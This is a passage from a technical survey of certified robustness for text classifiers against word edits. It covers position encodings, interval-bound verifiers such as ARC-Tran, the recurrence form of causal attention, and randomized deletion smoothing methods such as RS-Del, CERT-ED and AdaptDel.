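Two words on the same side of a deletion stay the same distance apart, so their score doesn't change. Only the 90 pairs with a word on each side of the gap move one place closer together. Deleting the first word changes no scores, because all the remaining words are on the same side of the gap.

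ALiBi subtracts $m(i - l)$ from the attention score between a query at position $i$ and a word at position $l$, where $m$ is a fixed slope for each attention head. Deleting one word raises every score between a query after the gap and a word before it by exactly $m$. This multiplies the weight of the words before the gap by $e^m$ relative to those after it. In a model with eight heads, the slopes range from $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to $\tfrac{1}{256}$, so this factor ranges from 1.65 to 1.004.

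T5 learns its biases and uses the same one for a range of longer distances, so some pairs across the gap keep their scores. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) used a similar scheme a year before the Transformer. An optional part of the model learns a separate bias for each distance up to 10 words and one shared bias for all longer distances. With these biases, 36 of the 90 pairs across the gap would be unaffected, since their words are more than 10 places apart both before and after the deletion.

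**Rotary encodings.** The model splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the word's place. The score then depends on the difference between the two rotations. Each pair of coordinates contributes

$$r\,r' \cos\big(\phi + (i - l)\theta\big),$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the lengths of the query and key in that pair, $\phi$ is the angle between them before rotation, and $\theta$ is the rotation per place. If both words are after the gap, the deletion turns them by the same angle and the score stays the same. Across the gap, the contribution changes by at most $2\,r\,r' \sin(\theta/2)$.

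This change depends on the words as well as the distance, so rotary encodings are probably harder to verify than ALiBi, where the change is a known constant. If a verifier bounds the rotated queries and keys separately, it could also lose the benefit of relative distance, because the bounds would allow one word to move without the other. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* ranks the encodings in a similar order for a different problem, predicting how well a model handles texts longer than those it was trained on. There, relative encodings can be easier to analyse than learned vectors because the number of parameters doesn't grow with the length of the text, but rotary encodings are hard to analyse.

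Without a position encoding, inserting or deleting words doesn't change the attention scores between the remaining words. But the model loses most of its information about word order. A one-layer model that classifies a text from its last token can't distinguish "good , not bad ." from "bad , not good .", because the full stop attends to the same words in both. Cho and colleagues prove that no one-layer Transformer without position information can fully solve a task that depends on order, such as addition.

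Leaving out position encodings doesn't guarantee that a model with more than one layer is unaffected by position, because a causal model can compute positions without them. For example, suppose a text always begins with a special token whose value is 1, and all other tokens have the value 0. A head that attends equally to every token up to and including the current one outputs $1/n$ at position $n$, and the next layer can use this as a position encoding. Deleting an earlier token with value 0 then changes the tenth token's output from $1/10$ to $1/9$.

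The counts in the table also cover only the first layer. That layer's output at each word after the gap usually changes under every scheme, because the deleted word no longer contributes to the average. Later layers compute their scores from those outputs, so those scores can change even between two words on the same side of the gap.

Extending ARC-Tran to relative encodings would take extra bookkeeping. To score an early word against the last word, the verifier needs the distance between them in the edited text, which depends on edits it hasn't processed yet. It could run the recursion separately for each possible list of final rule counts, at most $\prod_r (\delta_r + 1)$ in total. Added position vectors raise the same problem, because the last word's query contains the vector for its final position.

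### Certifying deletion in a model that ignores word order

Four years before ARC-Tran, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness Under Text Deletion Interventions*, certified an attention model against deletions. They didn't have to handle position shifts because they chose the basic model of Parikh and colleagues, which doesn't use word order.

That model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. It uses attention to match the words of each sentence with those of the other, processes each word together with its match, and adds up the results, so reordering the words in a sentence doesn't change the output. The model correctly classified 86.3% of the test pairs in SNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs, and adding the distance biases raised this only to 86.8%.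 Neither version classified "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" as contradicting a sentence in which horses pull a carriage holding people and a dog.

Welbl and colleagues wanted to prove something different from S-robustness. Models for this task often become more confident when words disappear. In one example, the predicted probability that the premise implies the hypothesis rose from 86.4% to 91.9% after the removal of some premise words. For a fifth of the SNLI test set, it was possible to delete at least 78% of the premise without lowering the model's confidence. The property they verified is

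$$P(\hat{y} \mid x') \leq P(\hat{y} \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ obtained by deleting words from } x,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction on the full text. A model can satisfy this and still change its answer after a deletion, as long as it doesn't become more confident in the original one. The property can also be too strict, because removing a word such as "somewhat" might justify more confidence.

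The verifier begins by working out the effect of deleting a single word:

1. It removes the word's attention scores. All other scores stay the same, because the model computes each one from two words and nothing else.
2. Where the deleted word had an attention weight $a_r$, it divides the remaining weights by $1 - a_r$ so that they sum to 1 again. If the weights were ½, ⅛ and ⅜ and the first word goes, the others become ¼ and ¾.
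3. It repeats this for every word that could be deleted and takes the smallest and largest value of each coordinate.
4. It carries these intervals through the remaining layers to get an upper limit on the probability of $\hat{y}$. If this is no higher than the probability on the full text, the property holds.

Deleting several words works in a similar way and reuses some of the bounds for single words. Steps 1 and 2 are exact, so only steps 3 and 4 lose precision.

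ARC and this method both use interval bounds for deletions, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues go too far in arguing that these bounds can't verify insertions and deletions because they require an input of fixed length. Intervals need a fixed number of coordinates, but a verifier can apply them to an LSTM's state or to a sum over words, both of which have the same size for every text. The convolutional classifiers that Abad Rocamora and colleagues certify also sum over the text and have no position encodings.

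The table gives SNLI results in percent. An input counts as verified only if the model also classifies the full text correctly. The search column gives the share of inputs that the model classified correctly and for which a heuristic search found no violation. For texts of up to 12 tokens, Welbl and colleagues could also check every possible deletion.

| Training | Plain accuracy | Verified | No violation found by search | Verified, short texts | Exhaustive, short texts |
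|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Random deletions | 76.4 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Deletions found by search | 76.1 | 5.5 | 23.8 | 5.1 | 31.9 |
| Interval bounds | 75.5 | 18.4 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 20.7 |

For the ordinary LSTMs described earlier, low certified accuracy came mostly from loose bounds. Here the ordinary model violates the property on nearly all inputs, and on short texts the share that satisfies it is less than one percentage point higher than the share the verifier can prove. Training on deletions found by search produced the best model on short texts. The property held for 31.9% of them, but the verifier could prove it for only 5.1%.

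Training with interval bounds lowered plain accuracy much more on MNLI, a second dataset with longer premises. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 45.0%, while the verified share rose from 7.8% to 17.4%. Verifying 300 SNLI inputs took 3 seconds, while a search capped at 200,000 deletions per input took nearly 13 hours.

Welbl and colleagues saw their method as a step towards verifying BERT, and named the network's depth and its splitting of words into pieces as the main obstacles. They didn't mention position encodings, but these would break step 1. BERT adds learned position vectors, so deleting a word changes the scores of all the words after it. For a single deletion, the verifier could recompute those scores with the correct positions. But Welbl and colleagues allow any number of deletions, so the 48th word of a premise could end up in any of 48 positions. An interval covering all of them would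 probably be too wide to prove anything. *Text-CRS* (2023) avoids this problem by treating a deleted word as padding and certifying the model by random smoothing.

### Do position encodings make a model easier to attack?

He and Xing (2026) argue in *Impact of Positional Encoding* that trainable position encodings make the model itself less robust, apart from any difficulty they cause a verifier. They prove upper bounds, with and without position encodings, on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data.

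The model is a Transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each input is a list of $t$ worked examples of a linear function followed by a new point, and the model must predict the function's value at that point. The model adds a trainable vector at each place in the list. An attacker can move the example points and the new point by a total distance of at most $\varepsilon$, but can't add or remove any.

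Without position encodings, the bound on the gap shrinks as the list of examples grows. Trainable encodings add a term that doesn't shrink with the length of the list. With $m$ training inputs and points in $d$ dimensions, the extra term is

$$\frac{C\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{m}} \;\text{ without an attack, and in proportion to }\; \frac{C\sqrt{d} + C\varepsilon}{\sqrt{m}} \;\text{ with one.}$$

He and Xing assume that the constant $C$ limits how much the encodings can change the linear function the model effectively applies. They conclude from the larger term that position encodings make Transformers more vulnerable.

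The proof doesn't establish this, because both results are upper bounds, and a model with a higher bound need not have a larger gap. The simulations are better evidence. He and Xing trained models on 309 tasks and tested them on 9,991 others. The models with trainable encodings had the larger gap at every list length, with and without an attack. At the attack strength in this comparison, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ with $d = 5$, the added $C\varepsilon$ is less than 1% of $C\sqrt{d}$, so the formula predicts almost no extra harm from the attack through that term.

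The task also puts position encodings at a disadvantage. The order of the examples doesn't affect the right answer, so the encodings add parameters to fit but no useful information. In sentiment classification, word order can decide the label, and a model without information about order would make errors that this experiment can't show. He and Xing also multiplied the usual starting size of the encodings by 25, to bring them closer to the size of the other inputs. Rotary encodings, which have no trainable parameters, gave a gap close to that of the model with no encodings. This suggests that the extra parameters cause the harm, rather than the position information.

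## Rewriting causal attention as a recurrence

Correct position vectors aren't enough to make ARC work on a Transformer. ARC carries its bounds from word to word in the LSTM's state, and attention has no such state.

### Storing every earlier word

Zhang and colleagues first consider the direct solution of storing the queries, keys and values of all earlier words, despite the extra memory. Their classifier reads only the output at the last token, so the verifier could drop the earlier queries but would still need the keys and values. If each key and value has 64 numbers, a twenty-word text requires storing 2,560 numbers per attention head, and ARC needs a separate list of keys and values for each of its sets of edited prefixes.

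The stored lists also make the bounds looser. Zhang and colleagues show this with the text "A B", where "a" is a synonym of "A", "b" is a synonym of "B", and the attacker may substitute one word. Exactly one substitution gives two strings, "a B" and "A b". ARC joins their lists of keys position by position:

- The first interval must cover the keys of "a" and "A".
- The second must cover the keys of "B" and "b".

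The joined list therefore also contains the keys of "a b", which uses two substitutions, so the verifier has to prove the label for a string that exceeds the budget.

For example, suppose all attention scores are equal, capital letters have the value 0 and small letters have the value 1. Both permitted strings average to ½, but the joined list of values allows anything in $[0, 1]$, because "a b" averages to 1 and "A B" to 0.

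In longer texts, the budget no longer tightens the bounds. If the budget is two and each of twenty words has one synonym, there are 190 strings with exactly two substitutions. Together these strings include both forms of every word, so the joined list admits all $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations.

Edits that change the length cause the same problem. Duplicating one word of "to the movie" gives "to to the movie", "to the the movie" or "to the movie movie". Listing the possible words at each position and allowing every combination also admits "to to movie movie", which is missing "the".

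ARC could avoid some of these false combinations by recording the last $k$ edits instead of only the last one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would multiply the running time by the text's length to the power $k - 1$. For twenty words and $k = 3$, the factor is about 400. They instead look for a way to compute attention in which each step depends only on the previous one.

### A running total and a running average

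Let $s_i = q_n \cdot k_i$ be the score of word $i$ for the last word's query, and let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ be the sigmoid function. The first recurrence keeps the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores:

$$g_1 = s_1, \qquad g_i = \log\left(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}\right).$$

The second keeps the weighted average of the values read so far:

$$f_1 = v_1, \qquad f_i = v_i\,\sigma(s_i - g_{i-1}) + f_{i-1}\,\sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i).$$

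The two sigmoids always sum to 1, so each step mixes the new value with the old average. Zhang and colleagues prove by induction, in two parts, that $f_n$ equals the attention output at word $n$.

For the total, $e^{g_1} = e^{s_1}$ by definition. If $e^{g_{i-1}}$ is the sum of the first $i - 1$ exponentials, then $e^{g_i} = e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}$ is the sum of the first $i$.

For the average, multiply the top and bottom of each sigmoid by a suitable exponential to get

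$$\sigma(s_i - g_{i-1}) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{g_i}}, \qquad \sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i) = \frac{e^{g_{i-1}}}{e^{g_i}}.$$

The first fraction is the new word's share of the total, which is its softmax weight among the first $i$ words. Now assume that $f_{i-1}$ is the correct average of the first $i - 1$ values, so that $f_{i-1} = \sum_{j<i} v_j e^{s_j} / e^{g_{i-1}}$. Multiplying by the second fraction replaces the old total with the new one:

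$$f_i = \frac{v_i e^{s_i}}{e^{g_i}} + \frac{\sum_{j<i} v_j e^{s_j}}{e^{g_i}} = \frac{\sum_{j \leq i} v_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j \leq i} e^{s_j}}.$$

This is softmax attention over the first $i$ words. The case $i = 1$ holds because a single word has a weight of 1.

For example, if three words have scores $0$, $\ln 2$ and $\ln 3$ and values 6, 0 and 2, the exponentials of the scores are 1, 2 and 3. The softmax weights are then ⅙, ⅓ and ½, and the output is $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$. The recurrence computes the same output one word at a time.

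| Word | Value | Total of exponentials, $e^{g_i}$ | Weight of the new word | Running average, $f_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | ⅔ | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | ½ | 2 |

For a given query, the pair $(f_i, g_i)$ replaces the LSTM state. It has a fixed size, 65 numbers for a head with 64-dimensional values, and the verifier can discard each word after processing it. ARC's recursion then proceeds as before, with each word's key and value computed from the embedding $e_{i,j}$ for its shifted position.

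The recurrence also removes the false string from "A B". After one substitution, ARC joins the running averages of "a B" and "A b". With the values above, both are ½, so their join is the single number ½ instead of $[0, 1]$.

### Earlier and later versions of the recurrence

The recurrence for $g$ was not new. Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, had a different purpose, to reduce how often a graphics card reads from memory. Exponentiating a large score can exceed the range of numbers a computer can store, so standard software first finds the largest score and subtracts it from all the others. That takes an extra pass through the data. Milakov and Gimelshein update the largest score $m$ and the total $d$ together:

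$$m_j = \max(m_{j-1}, s_j), \qquad d_j = d_{j-1}\,e^{m_{j-1} - m_j} + e^{s_j - m_j}.$$

Whenever a larger score appears, the first term rescales the old total. The two versions are related by $g_j = m_j + \ln d_j$. In the example above, $m_3 = \ln 3$ and $d_3 = 2$, so $g_3 = \ln 6$. Milakov and Gimelshein also prove their version by induction. Their method cut memory accesses from four to three per score and made softmax up to 1.3 times faster. Zhang and colleagues don't cite this work, but they compute $g$ in a similar way for numerical safety, adding a small correction to the larger of $g_{i-1}$ and $s_i$.

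They add the running average, which matters for verification. A simpler method would carry the weighted sum of the values alongside the total and divide at the end, but this can give much looser bounds. Suppose two words both have scores in $[0, 1]$ and values of 10. The output must be 10, but the weighted sum lies in $[20, 54.4]$ and the total in $[2, 5.44]$, so interval division gives $[3.7, 27.2]$. With a running average, the verifier computes a mix of 10 and 10, which is exactly 10.

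The average also has the form $a_i f_{i-1} + b_i$. As *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) explains, a technique called parallel scan can compute recurrences of this form for all positions at once. It works because two consecutive steps combine into one step of the same form. This helps with ordinary numbers, but ARC joins different edits between steps, and the join of two such formulas does not have this form.

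### Bounding the running average

Bounding $g$ is easy, although Zhang and colleagues don't spell out a rule. Since $g_i$ increases with both $g_{i-1}$ and $s_i$, a verifier can compute its lower bound from their lower bounds and its upper bound from their upper bounds. This is better than applying interval arithmetic to each part of the numerically stable formula, which gives looser bounds because each input appears twice. With both inputs in $[0, 1]$, that method gives $[0.31, 1.69]$ instead of the correct $[0.69, 1.69]$.

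The average is harder. Let $p$ be the previous average $f_{i-1}$, $v$ the new value and $w$ the new word's weight. The plain formula, $vw + p(1 - w)$, uses $w$ twice. Interval arithmetic treats the two uses as independent, so the weights $w$ and $1 - w$ no longer have to sum to 1. For two values of 10 with scores in $[0, 1]$, the plain formula gives $[5.4, 14.6]$.

Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrite the average in two ways:

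$$f_i = p + (v - p)\,w, \qquad f_i = v + (p - v)(1 - w).$$

Each form uses only one of the two weights. The verifier computes an interval from each form and keeps their intersection, which is safe because the true result must lie in both intervals. When both values are 10, each form gives exactly 10.

The new forms also repeat variables, since $p$ appears twice in the first and $v$ twice in the second. Zhang and colleagues give no worked example, so the table tests the rule on made-up intervals, with the previous average in $[2, 3]$ and the new value in $[0, 1]$.

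| Method | Weight in $[0, 1]$ | Weight in $[0.4, 0.6]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain formula | $[0, 4]$ | $[0.8, 2.4]$ |
| $p + (v - p)w$ | $[-1, 3]$ | $[0.2, 2.6]$ |
| $v + (p - v)(1 - w)$ | $[0, 4]$ | $[0.4, 2.8]$ |
| Intersection of the two rewritten forms | $[0, 3]$ | $[0.4, 2.6]$ |
| True range | $[0, 3]$ | $[0.8, 2.2]$ |

The intersection is exact when nothing is known about the weight, whereas the plain formula is too wide. The plain formula does better when the weight is already well known. For a weight of exactly ½, it gives the exact interval, $[1, 2]$, while the intersection gives $[0.5, 2.5]$, which is twice as wide.

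The rule can give an interval for the average that extends beyond the range of the numbers being averaged. For two values in $[0, 1]$ with equal weights, it gives $[-0.5, 1.5]$. For twenty such values with equal scores, applying it word by word gives $[-9.5, 10.5]$.

A different rule gives the exact range if $p$, $v$ and $w$ can vary independently. The weights are never negative, so for any fixed $w$ the average is lowest when $p$ and $v$ are both at their lower limits and highest when both are at their upper limits. With $p$ and $v$ fixed, the average is a straight-line function of $w$, so its extremes occur at the ends of the weight's interval. Let $\underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$ be the limits of $p$, and likewise for $v$ and $w$. Then

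$$\min f_i = \min_{w \in \{\underline{w},\, \overline{w}\}} \left[\,w\,\underline{v} + (1 - w)\,\underline{p}\,\right], \qquad \max f_i = \max_{w \in \{\underline{w},\, \overline{w}\}} \left[\,w\,\overline{v} + (1 - w)\,\overline{p}\,\right].$$

In the second column of the table, the lower limit is the smaller of 1.2 and 0.8, and the upper limit is the larger of 2.2 and 1.8. This gives the true range, $[0.8, 2.2]$, using four weighted averages per coordinate, which is about as much arithmetic as the published rule requires.

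How much precision the published rule loses in practice depends on the edits. ARC treats an untouched word and a replaced word as separate branches, then joins the results. An untouched word has one known value, and so does a replacement if the edit rule allows only one synonym. When $v$ is a single number, the second rewritten form contains each uncertain quantity only once, so it is already exact for independent inputs. The published rule loses precision only where an edit rule allows several replacements for the same word, and the budget limits how many such replacements one text can contain.

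Some error remains even though the calculation is exact for independent inputs, because these inputs aren't independent. An example is "to the movie" with either "to" or "the" deleted, using the scores and values from the numerical check. The example ignores position vectors so that the scores don't change.

1. If "the" remains, the average is 0 and the total is 2. If "to" remains, the average is 6 and the total is 1. The joins are $[0, 6]$ for the average and $[1, 2]$ for the total.
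2. "Movie" adds an exponential of 3, so its weight is between $3/(3 + 2) = 0.6$ and $3/(3 + 1) = 0.75$.
3. Both the published rule and the exact one give $[1.2, 3.6]$ for the final average.

The true results are 1.2 for "the movie" and 3 for "to movie". Reaching 3.6 would require combining the value of "to" with the score of "the". The join loses the connection between a prefix's average and its total, just as it loses connections between the coordinates of an LSTM state. Zhang and colleagues suggest zonotopes as a possible improvement, since they can represent the constraint that the two sigmoids sum to 1.

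### What the title claim means

Zhang and colleagues call their result an equivalence between a one-layer decoder-only Transformer and a two-layer RNN. The RNN has two layers because there are two recurrences, and $f$ uses the output of $g$. The theorem is correct, but it covers the output at only one word. Every step of the recurrence uses the score $q_n \cdot k_i$, where $q_n$ is the query of the last word, so the network can't process the first word until the last word is available.

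Unlike in an ordinary RNN, the state after "to the" depends on the final word. In the numerical check, let the keys be $0$, $\ln 2$ and $\ln 3$, and let "movie" have a query of 1. After "to the", the running average is 2 and the total is 3. If "film" replaces "movie", with the same key and value but a query of 2, the scores of "to" and "the" become $0$ and $\ln 4$, so the average after "to the" is 1.2 and the total is 5.

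A Transformer layer also produces an output at every word, and each output has its own query, so the recurrence must start again from the beginning for each word. For a text of twenty words, this takes $1 + 2 + \cdots + 20 = 210$ steps, whereas an RNN takes 20. A one-layer classifier that uses only the last output does not need the other outputs.

A recurrence that works for every query needs a much larger state. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) separates the query from the keys by expanding the exponential as a series. When queries and keys are single numbers,

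$$e^{qk} = 1 + qk + \frac{(qk)^2}{2!} + \frac{(qk)^3}{3!} + \cdots$$

so the network can accumulate the sums of $v_i$, $k_i v_i$, $k_i^2 v_i$ and so on without knowing $q$, and multiply by powers of $q$ at the end. Each power requires its own RNN, and there are infinitely many powers. When keys have $d$ numbers and values have $e$, the RNN for the $m$th power has a state of $d^m \times e$ numbers. With 64 of each, the third power alone needs about 16.8 million.

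As a function of the query $q$, the softmax total $\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i}$ is different for every collection of keys. A state that gives the right total for any later query must therefore determine all the keys read so far. Zhang and colleagues fix the query in advance, which allows them to replace this information with a single number.

The theorem also does not require the model to be decoder-only. In a one-layer model, the last word attends to the whole text whether or not the attention is causal. The same recurrences would compute the output at any one position of a one-layer encoder if they ran over every word in the text.

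### How the verifier could obtain the final query

The dependence on the last word is a problem for ARC, which saves work by sharing prefixes between strings with different endings. Zhang and colleagues define the query as

$$q_n = W_q\, e_{n, m(n)},$$

where $W_q$ is the query matrix and $m(n)$ is the original position of the word that is now last. The query can therefore change in two ways. Substituting the last word changes its embedding, and inserting or deleting a word anywhere changes its position. But ARC knows neither the final word nor its final position while it is still reading the beginning of the text.

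The paper doesn't explain what the verifier uses for the query $q_n$ before it reaches the last word. It says that ARC's indices track the edited text and the mapping $m$, which is enough to find the position of the word ARC is currently reading.

Using the original query for all edits would be unsound. In the example above, the original query gives a final average of 2 for both "to the movie" and "to the film". With the correct query of 2, the exponentials for "to the film" are 1, 4 and 9, and the average is $24/14$, or about 1.71. If the classifier is right exactly when the average is above 1.8, the verifier would certify a text that an attacker can get misclassified by swapping in one synonym.

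One sound solution is to use an interval that covers all possible final queries. For the two endings here, the query is in $[1, 2]$ and the final average is bounded by $[1.5, 2]$. The lower limit is below the true 1.71 because the interval lets the query take one value when scoring "the" and another when scoring the last word. This error can build up in longer texts because the same uncertain query enters every score.

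The verifier could also run the recursion once for each possible query, which gives the exact values of 1.71 and 2 here. With a threshold of 1.6, this method would produce a certificate but the interval method would not.

Separate runs would be practical for the perturbation space that Zhang and colleagues tested, which allows two duplications and two synonyms. The last word can be in three positions, depending on whether the attacker duplicates zero, one or two words. If that word has one synonym, there are six possible queries. A run for a text with no duplications doesn't need the sets for prefixes that contain duplications, so the total work is at most about four times that of ARC with a known query. Many sentences in SST2 end in a full stop, which has no synonym, so they require only three queries and about twice the work.

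Readers can't tell from the published accuracies which method the verifier uses. Certified accuracy is below exhaustive accuracy for every model in the experiment, as soundness requires, but that would probably also be true if a few certificates were wrong. Finding such errors would require checking each certified sentence against all its edited versions. Zhang and colleagues already enumerated these to compute exhaustive accuracy, so the check would take little extra work.

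A one-layer encoder would avoid the problem if it always started the text with the same marker and classified from the output at that marker. Edits to the words after the marker would change neither its embedding nor its position, so the query would be constant and ARC could share prefixes as it does for an LSTM.

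## Certificates from random deletion and from Lipschitz bounds

A verifier that propagates intervals through a Transformer must account for the position vector each word receives after an edit. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of a text, avoids this problem because it only runs the model on real strings. The model numbers the words of each copy as it would any other input, so every position encoding is correct. The proof only has to bound how far an edit can shift the vote, so the model can have any depth and any kind of position encoding.

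The random changes used in smoothing have to suit the edits being certified against. RanMASK, an earlier smoothing method, replaces random words with mask tokens, keeping the text's length. Its certificate covers only substitutions, because an insertion shifts the later words and the masked copies of the original and edited texts no longer match.

In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues instead delete each token independently with probability $p$ and keep the rest in order. Deletion alone is enough to certify against insertions, deletions and substitutions, because two texts that differ by a few edits become identical once the differing tokens are deleted.

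### How far an edit can move the vote

With $p = \tfrac12$, the texts "to the movie" and "to the film" each have eight equally likely copies. Four copies of the first text omit "movie": "to the", "to", "the" and the empty string. The four copies of the second text that omit "film" are the same. If the model is right on seven of the eight copies of "to the movie", it is wrong on at most one of the four shared copies, so it is right on at least three of the eight copies of "to the film".

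The general proof works the same way. Let $\mu$ be the probability that the model gives the correct label to a random copy of $x$, and let $\bar{x}$ be the edited text. Suppose the longest string that deletions can produce from both leaves out $a$ words of $x$ and $b$ words of $\bar{x}$.

1. With probability $p^a$, the random deletion removes all $a$ of those words from $x$. What remains is a random copy of the common string. Let $q$ be the probability that the model is right on such a copy.
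2. All other deletions together have probability $1 - p^a$, so they add at most that much to the correct vote. Therefore $\mu \leq p^a q + 1 - p^a$, which gives $p^a q \geq \mu - 1 + p^a$.
3. With probability $p^b$, the random deletion removes all $b$ words from $\bar{x}$, and the remainder is again a random copy of the common string. The correct vote on $\bar{x}$ is therefore at least $p^b q$.

Combining the last two steps gives

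$$\mu(\bar{x}) \;\geq\; p^{\,b-a}\left(\mu - 1 + p^a\right).$$

A deletion adds one to $a$, an insertion adds one to $b$, and a substitution adds one to both. Substitutions are the worst case, so after any $r$ edits the correct vote is still at least $\mu - 1 + p^r$. With two labels, the prediction can't change while this is above one half, and the certified radius is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

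Suppose the method deletes 90% of words and the correct label wins 80% of the vote. After three edits, the label still has at least $0.8 - 1 + 0.9^3 = 0.529$ of the vote. A fourth edit could lower its share to 0.456, which is below half, so the certified radius is 3.

The radius is larger if the attacker has fewer options. With the same numbers, it is 4 against an attacker who can only insert words and 8 against one who can only delete them. The table of radii in *RS-Del* lists these two cases under the opposite names, because its formulas count the edits that turn $\bar{x}$ back into $x$. A reader who looks up "insertions" for an attacker who inserts words into $x$ would wrongly claim a radius of 8, when the proof gives only 4.

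The deletion rate also limits how many edits can be certified. Even if every copy gets the correct label, the proof requires $p^r$ to be at least one half, so a method that deletes 90% of words can certify at most six edits. Certifying more edits requires deleting more of the text.

### From malware to film reviews

Huang and colleagues first tested deletion smoothing on malware detection, using MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a program as a sequence of bytes. The table gives results on the Sleipnir2 collection of Windows programs, on which MalConv without smoothing was 98.9% accurate. The formula above gives the values in the last column.

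| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median radius is at or close to the ceiling in every row, so for a typical program the vote is nearly unanimous and the deletion rate alone determines the radius. At a rate of 99.5%, the method certified 91% of programs against edits to 128 bytes. The median radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of file size, but edits this small can matter in practice. Huang and colleagues ran a standard set of hand-written detection rules on a second collection, and in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule.

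*CERT-ED* applies the method to text, using RoBERTa, a pre-trained Transformer encoder, as the base model. Huang and colleagues also use the runner-up's share of the vote, $\mu'$. An edit that takes votes from the winner can give them to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe as long as $\mu - 1 + p^r$ exceeds $\mu' + 1 - p^r$. In the example above, the radius rises from 3 to 4 if the runner-up has at most 10% of the vote.

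RoBERTa was trained on texts with randomly deleted words. For each test text, 1,000 copies were then used to choose a label and another 4,000 to compute the radius, which is measured in whole words.

| Dataset | Average words | Words deleted | RoBERTa alone | With smoothing | Median radius | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
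| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

These accuracies are surprisingly high given how little text the model receives. After deletion, an average IMDB review has 23 words left, and an average SatNews article has 19. Almost any tenth of a spam email is evidently enough to identify it. Film reviews get a much smaller radius, even though they are as long as the emails.

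Deleting this much text also removes most of the information that position encodings supply. At a deletion rate of 90%, two neighbouring words both survive in only 1% of copies, so an average review keeps about two of its 230 neighbouring pairs. The model still receives the surviving words in order, but "not" rarely appears beside the word it negates.

On the four datasets with longer texts, *CERT-ED* was more accurate than RanMASK and certified larger sets of strings. RanMASK was slightly more accurate on AG-News, perhaps because it preserves the length of the text, which may carry information when texts are short. Under actual attacks, *CERT-ED* did better in 38 of 50 settings. Its advantage was clearest against word substitutions and character edits. Results were mixed against attacks that insert or delete words, which only *CERT-ED* can certify against.

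### Deleting more from longer texts

A single deletion rate suits texts of one length. If the method keeps 10% of every text, a 40-word review shrinks to four words, while a 1,000-word review keeps 100, probably more than the model needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate depend on the number of words:

$$p(x) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right).$$

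Long texts all shrink to about $k$ words. On Yelp reviews, which average 134 words, a minimum deletion rate of 90% gives $k = 13$. A 400-word review then loses 96.75% of its words, which raises the highest possible radius against substitutions from 6 to 20.

The proof becomes harder because an insertion now changes the deletion rate for the whole text. The original and the edited text can still produce the same copies, but with different probabilities, and the ratio of those probabilities depends on the copy's length in words. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the model's correct votes fall on the copies that the edited text is least likely to produce relative to the original. Finding this worst case is a knapsack problem. The verifier sorts the shared copies by length and adds them up in order from one end until they account for the known share of correct votes.

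The resulting bound depends only on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions the attacker makes. To test a radius of 20, the verifier checks the 231 ways of dividing 20 edits among the three types, without listing the edited texts or running the model again.

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group. Huang and colleagues compared both versions with *CERT-ED* and RanMASK on Yelp, Spam-assassin, IMDB and LUN, again using RoBERTa. They report that adaptive deletion raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and enlarged the median certified set by up to 30 orders of magnitude.

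The gains are much smaller on Yelp, where the model must choose among five star ratings.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean certified radius | Median size of certified set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 69.3% | none | none |
| RanMASK | 57.2% | 0.61 | $10^{0}$ |
| CERT-ED | 58.6% | 0.75 | $10^{7.2}$ |
| AdaptDel | 57.0% | 0.99 | $10^{6.9}$ |
| AdaptDel+ | 56.2% | 0.77 | $10^{6.8}$ |

AdaptDel's mean radius is about a third higher than *CERT-ED*'s, but its median certified set is slightly smaller. The higher mean comes mainly from the longest quarter of reviews. Every smoothed model is more than ten points less accurate than RoBERTa alone, and none certifies even one word edit on average.

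### Fixed-length methods and the padding device

*Text-CRS* certifies against synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion by adding random noise to the word embeddings and shuffling the order of the sequence. Both kinds of noise help with deletion, because the method treats a deleted word as padding. Removing "the" from "to the movie" changes "the" into padding, which alters an embedding, and then moves the padding to the end, which alters the order.

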